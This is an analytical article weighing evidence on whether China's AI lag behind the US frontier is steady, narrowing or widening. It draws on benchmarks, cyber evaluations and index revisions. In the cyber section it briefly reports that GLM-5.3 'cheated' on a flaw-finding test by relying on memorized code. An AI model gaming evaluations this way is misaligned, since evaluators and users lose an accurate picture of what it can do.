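The lag has varied between four and 14 months, which counts against calling it constant. Most of that range comes from one model, GPT-4, and defenders of the steady view can reply that it was far ahead of everyone, including other American companies. The first American rival to match it was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 352 days later, and DeepSeek-V2 came out only 68 days after that. The 14 months were therefore largely OpenAI's lead over the rest of the industry.

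This explains the long lag, but the lag still counts, because the gap between two countries is measured between the best model in each, whichever company made it. By that definition, China was more than a year behind in the spring of 2024 and about three months behind that September, so the gap has not been constant since 2023. The claim that it has held steady can only cover the period since the autumn of 2024, which leaves two years of evidence.

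Even in those two years, the lag has changed by more than measurement error can explain. This is easier to see against the trend line that Epoch AI fitted to the American frontier, which smooths out the steps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* prefers fitted lines for the same reason. The line reached R1's score 68 days before R1 came out. The lag behind the line was 124 days for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, six months later, and 221 for Kimi K2.5. It peaked at 254 days with Qwen 3.6 Plus at the end of March 2026, then fell to 195 with Qwen3.7-Max and 156 with Kimi K3.

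Uncertainty in the scores doesn't account for the whole rise. If R1's true score was at the bottom of its 90 percent interval and Qwen 3.6 Plus's was at the top of its interval, their lags were 130 and 203 days. Even under these assumptions, which are the most favorable to a steady gap, the lag grew by more than two months. Chinese developers therefore can't all have kept to the same fixed delay.

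A looser version of the view is still plausible, in which the lag rises and falls between about two and eight months. The lag has fallen since March, which supports this version. Between the releases of Kimi K2.5 in January and Kimi K3 in July, the Chinese record rose by 9.1 points and the American record by 7.4.

The comparison of speeds also depends on its starting date. If the Chinese line starts with R1 instead of Qwen2.5-72B, which came out four months earlier, it rises by only 10.7 points a year. The American frontier gains 14, so the lag would grow by about three months every year. There is a good argument for starting with Qwen2.5-72B, because the American trend starts at the same date and R1 marks China's smallest lag on record. But the answer to whether China is keeping pace shouldn't depend on two fairly weak models from the end of 2024, as it does here.

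Averages over calendar years raise a similar doubt. With no allowance for ties, the daily lag averages 149 days in 2025 and 192 days from January to the start of September 2026. That six-week increase is too small to distinguish from chance with so few releases, but it is also consistent with the second year of a slow widening.

The small number of milestones weakens the case for a steady gap more than any of these objections. With so few releases, a change in the lag of less than about three months would probably go unnoticed, so finding no clear trend is only weak evidence that there is none. Large, lasting changes would be easier to detect. If a lag of five months in late 2024 had been shrinking by three months a year, it would have reached zero by the summer of 2026, but Kimi K3 was still more than four months behind. If the lag had been growing by six months a year, it would have been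 well over a year by then.

Later releases can also test this view. Chinese developers took between 116 and 286 days to match the American records of 2025. If nothing has changed, they should match Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, between early October 2026 and late March 2027. They have already done so on the Progress Index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro had outscored Fable 5 by November 4, within 148 days. Based on the same range, they should match Claude Fable 5.2, which set the ECI record in November 2026, between about March and August 2027.

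## The case that the gap has narrowed

Reports that China is catching up usually cite a shrinking percentage lead. The best-known figure comes from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and concludes that the gap "has effectively closed". The lead was more than 30 percent in May 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had over 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026).

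These points are ratings from Arena, a website that lets the public judge models. Visitors type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which only the difference between two players matters. If one model is D points above another, the chance that a voter prefers it is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

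In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. By the formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would choose the American model over the Chinese one only 56 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for a 300-point lead like GPT-4's in 2023. The best American and Chinese models were by then about as close as those of rival American companies, with OpenAI's best model 22 points behind Anthropic's and 17 ahead of ByteDance's.

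The percentage means very little, though, because such ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the American lead would shrink from 2.7 percent to 1.6 percent, and if it subtracted 1,000 points, the lead would grow to 8.4 percent. Neither change would affect the predicted votes.

Comparing only 2023 with 2026 also doesn't show when the gap narrowed. Nearly all the narrowing took place by February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points and the best American model, o1, had 1,405. The gap has since grown from 5 points to 39.

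Dividing each gap by the rate at which the American record was rising converts it to months. The American record gained 98 points in the 13 months to March 2026, or 7.5 a month, so a 39-point gap equals about five months. In the 21 months before February 2025 it gained 83 points, or four a month, which puts R1 a little over a month behind. The ECI gives similar lags, at 34 days for R1 and about five months for the record-setting Chinese models of April and May 2026. The Arena scores therefore suggest that the lag shrank substantially between 2023 and early 2025, then partly grew back.

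Stanford HAI finds such a reversal between open and closed models. The best closed model led the best open one by 174 points in May 2023, by 7 in August 2024 and by 49 in March 2026. A model with a 49-point lead wins 57 percent of votes. The report describes this gap as "reopened" and the other as closed, although voters would hardly notice the difference between the two gaps.

### Scores near the ceiling

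Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, has a series that falls more steadily, based on LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly replace the questions. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The gap was 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. In September, China Daily reported a figure of around 3 percent, which would be half of June's.

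A score on a test does have a natural zero, so these percentages are more meaningful than Arena's. But scores bunch together near a test's maximum, as they did in CAISI's mathematics competitions. Suppose that the leader's odds of solving a task are always exactly twice the follower's:

| Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 80% | 89% | 9 |
| 87% | 93% | 6 |
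| 94% | 97% | 3 |

The gap falls much as Bloomberg Intelligence's does, though neither model has gained on the other. The LiveBench series may still reflect a real narrowing, since new questions can keep scores away from the maximum. But the falling gap alone is not enough to tell whether Chinese models improved faster or scores were nearing the maximum.

Older benchmarks show how misleading the effect can be. In 2023 the best American models led the best Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on MMLU, MATH and HumanEval, which test general knowledge, mathematics and short programming tasks. By the end of 2024, according to crypto.news, the gaps were 0.3, 1.6 and 3.7 points. DeepSeek-V3, the best Chinese model at the time, was still 3.5 to 6 months behind on the ECI, although MMLU alone would have suggested that China had caught up.

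Some press reports treated two different measures of the gap as one. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) says the gap collapsed from 17.5–31.6 percentage points to 2.7 percent. The earlier figures are differences in test scores and the later one is a share of an Arena rating, so subtracting one from the other gives no meaningful result.

The June figure on LiveBench also came at a favourable time for China, since Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in the middle of that month. GLM-5.2 reached the top of LiveBench's ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job on its own, but it isn't among the Chinese records on the ECI.

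Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) cites an August Bloomberg analysis in which Chinese companies were deploying advanced models at a faster pace. More frequent releases can shorten the average daily lag even if each new model is as far behind as the last. That average is about three months longer than the lag at release if a model comes out every six months, but only about one month longer if one comes out every two months.

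The ECI shows a small gain of this kind. It took six months for another Chinese model to surpass Qwen3, and China's daily lag averaged about 190 days in that time. From April to September 2026, Chinese models that shortened the lag came out six to eight weeks apart, and the daily lag averaged about 170 days. But these newer models were further behind at release than Qwen3 had been, which offset most of the benefit of releasing more often.

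### Lags that have shrunk

Among estimates measured in months, the largest fall in the gap comes from yaroslavvb, who compared open and closed models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. DeepSeek-V3 matched Claude 3 Opus in December 2024 after a lag of 9.8 months, the longest in the comparison. By June 2026 the lag was between 2 and 3.5 months, with DeepSeek V4 Pro's the shortest at 2.2 months.

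A fall of six months or more would be far too large to attribute to chance, but much of it depends on where the index places DeepSeek-V3, which the ECI puts at most six months behind. The two indexes' estimates are closer for 2026, so they differ mainly on how large the gap was at the start.

Doubleword found that the open-weight lag had fallen steeply in coding but grown moderately in most other subjects. The most careful evidence of a shrinking lag comes from cybersecurity, which is close to coding because much of it is reading programs to find mistakes.

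That evidence is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the July 2026 study that paired open models with older closed ones. Both open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were Chinese. The study's 70 narrow tasks each test a specific skill. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text they read and write) per attempt.

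GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In AISI's internal tests, open models from January to September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months.

AISI got the same matches when it ran its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task. Still, the 70-task set is small. A score near 50 percent on it has a standard error of about 6 points, so closed models released a few months apart could be equally good matches. At expert level, where the strongest models have the most room to differ, each task counts for an eighth of the score.

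AISI also ran a much longer test on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A model must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and wasn't the best closed model even then.

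The published lag of "4 to 7 months" combines GLM-5.2's four-month lag on the narrow tasks with its seven-month lag on the network. DeepSeek's result on the network falls outside this range. The lag clearly shrank only on the narrow tasks, from 6–10 months to 4–5, since a seven-month lag on the network would have been normal in 2025.

AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. A model may also stop partway because it can't keep to a plan for that long, rather than because it lacks security skills. The cause of the longer lag is therefore uncertain, but both weaknesses matter in judging what a model can do unaided.

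Other limits of the study may make the lag look longer than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and says that this probably underestimates them slightly. It also gave all models the same number of tokens, although the Chinese models' tokens are much cheaper. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. If AISI had spent the same amount on each model instead, the Chinese models would have had more attempts and the lag might have been shorter.

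AISI warns against applying the result to other skills, and ECI data support that caution. The four Chinese models that set ECI records between January and September 2025 were an average of 3.8 months behind at release, compared with 5 months for the three from April to June 2026. So the lag in general capability grew slightly while the lag on AISI's narrow tasks fell. Chinese developers had been unusually weak in cybersecurity in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were about as far behind there as in everything else. That is real progress, but they can only make up for that extra weakness once, so it is a poor reason to expect the lag to keep falling.

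### Time horizons

A measure based on time has no maximum, so it avoids the bunching of test scores near the top. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to models. For each model, it fits an S-shaped curve that shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

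Horizons grow by doubling, so a lag in months follows from the ratio between two of them. If the leader's horizon doubles every T months, then

lag = T × log₂(leader's horizon / follower's horizon)

AISI reports that METR's results imply that AI models' time horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, a developer whose model has half the leader's time horizon is 4.2 months behind, and one whose model has a quarter of it is 8.4 months behind.

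In its report on the state of open-source AI, Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and estimated that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones but improving faster. The size of the lag is believable because it is close to Epoch AI's four months for open-weight models in 2026. It means the best closed models can handle tasks about twice as long as the best open ones can.

The claim that open models are improving faster needs more support, because small differences in the fitted doubling times greatly change how long open models would take to catch up. If closed models double their horizon every 4.2 months and open models every 4 months, a 4.4-month lag disappears after about seven years. If open models double theirs every 3.5 months, it disappears in less than two years.

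The open models' trend is also based on few measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation has limited capacity and may skip some releases. METR did measure Kimi K2 in November 2025, using an older set of tasks, and found a horizon of about an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a similar horizon, so the lag was more than eight months.

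Mozilla is also an advocate for open models. When Mozilla (2026) announced the report in July, it wrote that open models were "no longer playing catch-up" and put the performance gap at 3 percent. A lag of 4.4 months contradicts the first claim. The 3 percent figure is a gap in scores, so it has all the same problems as the LiveBench and Arena gaps.

Lyptus Research applied the same method to cybersecurity, using 291 tasks. According to The Decoder, it found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, so the open models' horizon was about half as long. The newest closed models in the study date from February 2026. The result falls between AISI's estimates of 6 to 10 months for 2025 and 4 to 5 months for spring 2026, in both date and length, as expected if the lag had been falling.

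However, a model's horizon depends heavily on how much text it may produce. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That 3.4-fold increase is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at 5.7 months per doubling. If one study gave the leader a higher token limit than the follower and another did not, their estimates of the lag could differ by more than the lag itself.

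### Whether the narrowing lasted

AISI's study came out when the best models were improving unusually quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity that AISI had recorded. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a version of its index called the Cyber ECI, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. GLM-5.2 had caught up with February's models, but AISI cautioned that this didn't predict whether open models would repeat the April jumps.

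A model can be only four months behind a rival and still score less than half as much on some tests. The American government's CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which confirms the four-month lag on AISI's narrow tasks. (CAISI put its overall capability six months behind.) But on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, while Mythos Preview, released two months earlier, scored 57. On a collection of difficult puzzles from security competitions, they scored 39 and 66 percent.

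Moonshot's Kimi K3 came a month after GLM-5.2 and was better. In the joint British and American evaluation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. On the 32-step network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. None of its 41 attempts on ExploitBench reached the highest severity level, which the best American models reached on about 20.

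The evaluation doesn't give a lag in months, and two reasonable ways of calculating one would give different answers. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the entire network. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, which puts China about three months behind by that milestone. If the milestone is completing the network in most attempts, as the two best American models did with six and seven out of ten, China hadn't reached it.

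GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, is the most informative case because several organisations tested it with different methods. In Z.ai's own results, reported in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, it scored slightly higher than the newer Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws, with 84.5 percent to 83.8. It scored much lower on ExploitBench, with 54.4 percent to 78. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated its lag at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

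Other testers found longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, based on the Cyber ECI. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had first seen closed models make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That gives a lag of up to eight months.

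| Tester | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| Lyptus Research | Open models up to early 2026 | 5.7 |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 |
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
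| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | Up to 8 |

Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag alone range from four to eight months. That spread is as large as the change AISI reported between 2025 and 2026, so comparing one tester's estimate with a later one from another tester could show a narrowing or widening that didn't happen. Only repeated tests by the same organisation are a reliable guide. The lag AISI measured on narrow tasks fell by at least a month between 2025 and mid-2026, and perhaps by as much as six. CAISI's estimate stayed at four months from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Together, these results suggest that the cyber lag shortened once and then stopped falling.

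Mythos Preview's jump may explain much of the disagreement about GLM-5.3. No closed model had scored between the February level and the much higher level that Mythos Preview reached in April. If GLM-5.3 landed in that range, it came out four months after Mythos Preview, the first American model to reach its level, and six months after the last American model it beat, which was released in February. These gaps are almost exactly CAISI's and Barry's figures. The date from which the gap is measured could also matter, because Epoch AI published its estimate in mid-October, when GLM-5.3 was already well over a month old.

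The most important dispute is therefore over how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, so a developer five months behind the trend would normally need about a year to match it. If GLM-5.3 matched it in four or five months, Chinese developers caught up much faster than usual, and this would be the best evidence that the gap is still shrinking.

Some test results suggest that the gap has narrowed. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) says that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived", five months after its announcement. Z.ai's 54 percent on ExploitBench is close to the 57 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview,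 although the two may have run the test differently.

Z.ai and Anthropic both had reasons to make the gap look small. Z.ai was selling GLM-5.3 as a challenger to Mythos, and Anthropic was warning about a rival that had released a powerful model without meaningful safeguards. Barry's estimate and Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 was closer to the winter's models. Irregular also found that code memorized in training had contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined on one flaw-finding test. It had seen the same problem in closed models.

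By the time Irregular published its results, the best American models had improved again. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by the company, whereas GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13. The two sets of scenarios weren't identical, but their difficulty would have to differ greatly to explain the whole gap in scores.

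## The case that the gap has widened

American releases such as GPT-6 Astra are also the main evidence for the opposite view, that China is falling further behind. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best Chinese model trailed the leader by 3 points in October 2026 and by 18 in November. Older evidence comes from a May 2026 CAISI report that put China eight months behind the United States. Some of the press took the report as proof of a growing gap.

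### CAISI's four assessments

CAISI published its first comparison on September 30, 2025, after testing three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. CAISI did not estimate how many months behind DeepSeek was.

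CAISI didn't estimate a lag for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking either, which it tested in November 2025, but the scores allow a rough estimate. Three of the eight tests were of agentic work, in which a model had to program or hack on its own. Anthropic's Opus 4, which was more than five months older, was ahead on all three, scoring 47 to 67 percent against Kimi's 40 to 56. Kimi beat Opus 4 on three of the five tests of knowledge and mathematics and was less than a point behind on the other two. Kimi's lag was therefore more than five months in agentic work and probably shorter in knowledge and mathematics.

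CAISI first estimated the lag in months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results had shown the model matching American models that were only two months old. In July, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months.

| Domain and test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
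|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 39% |
| Cybersecurity: ExploitBench | 41% | – | 21% |
| Software: PortBench | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Science: FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% | – |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 97% | 99% |
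| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% | 98% |

The scores hardly support reading the fall from eight months to six as rapid catching up. On the eight tests given to both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 scores an average of 1.5 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and more than half of that lead comes from a single cybersecurity test. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which is four months newer than GPT-5, its match for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Either GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are so close on CAISI's scale that a small gain in score cuts the estimated lag by months, or the change of tests between the two reports affected the result. In both cases, a two-month difference is too small to count as a trend in either direction.

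CAISI's later work on Chinese models has been about cybersecurity. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI was preliminary and based the model's overall cyber score on one benchmark with 41 tasks. CAISI's overall assessments therefore include only two estimates of the lag in months, and the later one is shorter.

### What the press saw in the chart

The idea that CAISI had found a widening gap comes mainly from a chart in the May report. The chart plots the capability of American and Chinese models over time, with a fitted line for each country, and the lines diverge. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took this to mean that the gap keeps widening. It added that the Artificial Analysis index, which no government backs, showed a roughly constant gap over the same period.

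CAISI writes that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC [People's Republic of China] frontier by roughly 8 months", which describes a typical lag over the whole period. It does not claim in the text that the gap has widened.

If both trends are straight lines, the lag in months is the gap in points divided by the American line's constant slope, so the lag and the gap grow in proportion. Taken literally, lines that draw apart mean that both are growing, though the growth could be slow. If the Chinese line rises nine-tenths as steeply as the American one, the lag grows by a little over a month a year, and "roughly 8 months" remains a fair description for quite some time.

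But straight lines are misleading when progress speeds up. Suppose the leader gains 20 points a month for a year and 40 points a month for the next, and the follower is always six months behind. Over the two years the leader gains 720 points and the follower 600, because the follower spends six months longer at the slower pace. Lines drawn from the first point to the last rise by 30 and 25 points a month. The gap between them grows from 120 points to 240, which at 30 points a month looks like a lag that has doubled from four months to eight, even though the true lag was six months throughout.

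Going by CAISI's scores, American progress seems to have sped up. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, so GPT-5, the August 2025 model it matches, should score about the same. Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 in April, which are gains of about 200 points in the first six months and 260 in the next two or three. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as DeepSeek V4 Pro and raised DeepSeek's deficit from 199 points, measured against Opus 4.6, to 460. DeepSeek's lag in time was eight months either way, because it is counted from GPT-5's release.

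So there is good evidence that the gap in points widened in the spring of 2026. The evidence that the gap in months widened is weaker, because two lines fitted to accelerating progress would diverge anyway.

Epoch AI's ECI scores show the gap in months widening, then partly narrowing. The lag at release rose from about one month for DeepSeek-R1 to almost eight for Qwen 3.6 Plus in March 2026, then fell to around five. CAISI's estimate also fell, from eight months in late April, close to the ECI's peak, to six in June. CAISI's lags are one to three months longer than the ECI's for models of about the same date, so part of the widening between an ECI lag from 2025 and a CAISI lag from 2026 comes from the change of scale.

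### Objections to CAISI's figures

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American technology. When the first assessment came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder wrote that CAISI likely has a political agenda.

Commenters on the forum Hacker News had more specific complaints about the May report. One pointed out that two of the tests with the largest gaps, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, were CAISI's own. The commenter said this could mean either that DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests or that the US government had found that American models do best on tests only it can run. Another complained that the report left out GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese models that had come out a few weeks earlier.

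The choice of tests matters a great deal. When the five domains are weighted equally, as in CAISI's method, GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by an average of 20 percentage points across the nine tests. Almost 18 of those points come from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The lead on each of the other six tests is 7 points or less. If all nine tests counted equally, the average lead would be 14 points, mainly because the three mathematics tests, on which the models nearly tie, would carry more weight.

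Two facts weaken the charge of bias. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. And on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from a private foundation, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 33 points behind, about as far as on CAISI's own tests.

CAISI also took care not to handicap the Chinese models. It ran them on its own servers with the settings their developers recommend, and it checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2 it reproduced two of Z.ai's scores. On the mathematics tests it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. It also reported results unfavorable to American companies. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks.

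These precautions rule out careless testing and cherry-picking after the fact, but they don't settle which skills should count. CAISI gave cybersecurity as much weight as all of mathematics, which is a natural choice for a security agency. Someone who wanted a tutor for science students would weight the skills differently and find a much smaller gap.

The missing models probably made little difference to the lag. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model to date in the five domains. Kimi K2.6 scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index in April, which casts some doubt on that, but the difference was only 2 points. Missing models are a more serious problem for the slope of the Chinese line. CAISI had published assessments of only five Chinese models by May, so one stronger model at the end could make the line noticeably steeper.

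### From 3 points to 18

Hardly anyone was writing about a widening gap in the summer of 2026. On July 17, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model with the estimates of a six-to-12-month lead that had reassured American officials. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, 3 fewer than the leader, Claude Fable 5. But the blogger thezvi thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, and probably six.

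By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese companies had been competing at the frontier "just a few short months ago" and were now falling short of expectations.

Artificial Analysis had changed the index eight times since June, according to the version history in its methodology. Some changes were small corrections and others replaced whole tests. The company said that the best models had nearly mastered some of the older tests, and that private tests make it harder for developers to game the index. The weight on tests with private questions or answers doubled to 40 percent of the index in version 4.2, announced on September 4 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and rose to 45 percent in version 4.3 later that month.

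The same models therefore have very different scores on different versions:

| Model | 4.0 (from January) | 4.1 (from June) | 4.1.1 (from August) | 4.3–4.3.2 (from September) | 5.0 (from October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 60 | 62 | 50 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 59 | 61 | 47 | – |
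| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 51 | 52 | 38 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | – | – | 53 | 36 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 66 | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | – | 55 | 47 |

Chinese models lost more points than American ones at each of the three big revisions. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Kimi K2.6 six points behind GPT-5.5. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, which gave more weight to agentic tasks, and the difference grew to 12 points.

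In September the American models in the table lost 12 to 14 points and the Chinese one lost 17. GPT-5.6 Luna and the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro started almost level, with 52 and 53 points in the August scores that Willison reported, but had 38 and 36 on Artificial Analysis' version 4.3. DeepSeek's extra 3-point loss isn't explained by weaker models losing more points when tests get harder, since it started slightly ahead, though a single pair of models is weak evidence.

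A plot of the headline scores from April to December would therefore show Chinese models losing ground at every big revision, even if no developer had released anything. Raschka (2026) warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models, and keeps the totals from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 apart. The two versions are also hard to link because few models have scores on both. Only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's collection had a total on version 5.0 at the beginning of November.

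The gap has widened and narrowed within a single version. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that in January the leader on version 4.0 was 9 points ahead of the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-4.7. In April, the leader was 6 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 11 points above Kimi K2.6. On version 4.1, the leader was 9 points ahead of GLM-5.2 in June and 3 points ahead of Kimi K3 a month later.

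### New models or new tests?

The best way to separate the two causes is to compare scores on version 5.0 alone. On this version, Fable 5.2 has 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 47. Claude Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had named as the new leader on September 1, has 50, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. All three took the same tests, so of the 18 points between Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the American frontier has gained 15 since the beginning of September, and the other 3 are the distance between Kimi K3.1 Pro and September's leader.

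The change to version 5.0 may still explain part of the increase since October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55 points and the leader had 58. Kimi lost 8 points in the change. If October's leader also lost 8, the gap stayed at 3 points, and Fable 5.2 accounts for the whole increase to 18. If the leader lost only 3, as Fable 5.1 did between versions 4.3 and 5.0, the gap rose to 8 points before Fable 5.2 came out, and the new tests account for 5 points of the 15-point increase. This upper figure is rough, because Artificial Analysis also recalculated some of its ratings between versions 4.3 and 4.3.2.

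Tom's Hardware attributes part of the change to added benchmarks such as Omniscience, which tests knowledge and how often a model makes things up. Omniscience had been in the index since January, though version 5.0 has an updated edition. The new benchmarks were FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which together have 40 percent of the weight. Artificial Analysis also removed GDPval-AA, the test of professional work on which Kimi K3.1 Pro ties with the best American model, and which had 10 percent of the weight in version 4.3. Replacing a tied test of that weight with one on which Kimi is 18 points behind widens the gap by about 2 points.

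At least two-thirds of the autumn's widening is therefore real, in the sense that a much better American model came out and no Chinese model has matched it. But the widening is in points, and on the same company's Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind in early December. Its lag at release was shorter than Kimi K3's, although its gap in points is much larger.

The difference is due to Fable 5.2, which widened the gap in points without changing the date from which Kimi's lag is counted. On version 5.0, the lag is similar or slightly longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores just below Fable 5.1 on that version, so the first American model to reach Kimi's level came out at the beginning of September or somewhat earlier.

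This is also the best argument against relying on the three-month figure. When GPT-4 came out, a backward-looking lag could not have shown that China would need 14 months to match it. Fable 5.2 could be a similar leap. It scored 15 points higher than September's leader, and nobody knows yet how long a Chinese developer will take to match it. If none gets past the level of Fable 5.1 for a while, the lag will keep rising, and the gap in points will have been an early sign of that.

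### The nine-month forecast

The longest recent press figure for China's lag, nine months, is a forecast. Tom's Hardware starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It then suggests that the lag could grow to nine months if American companies stop Chinese ones from training on their models' outputs and chips become harder to get. The article gives no calculation for the nine-month figure.

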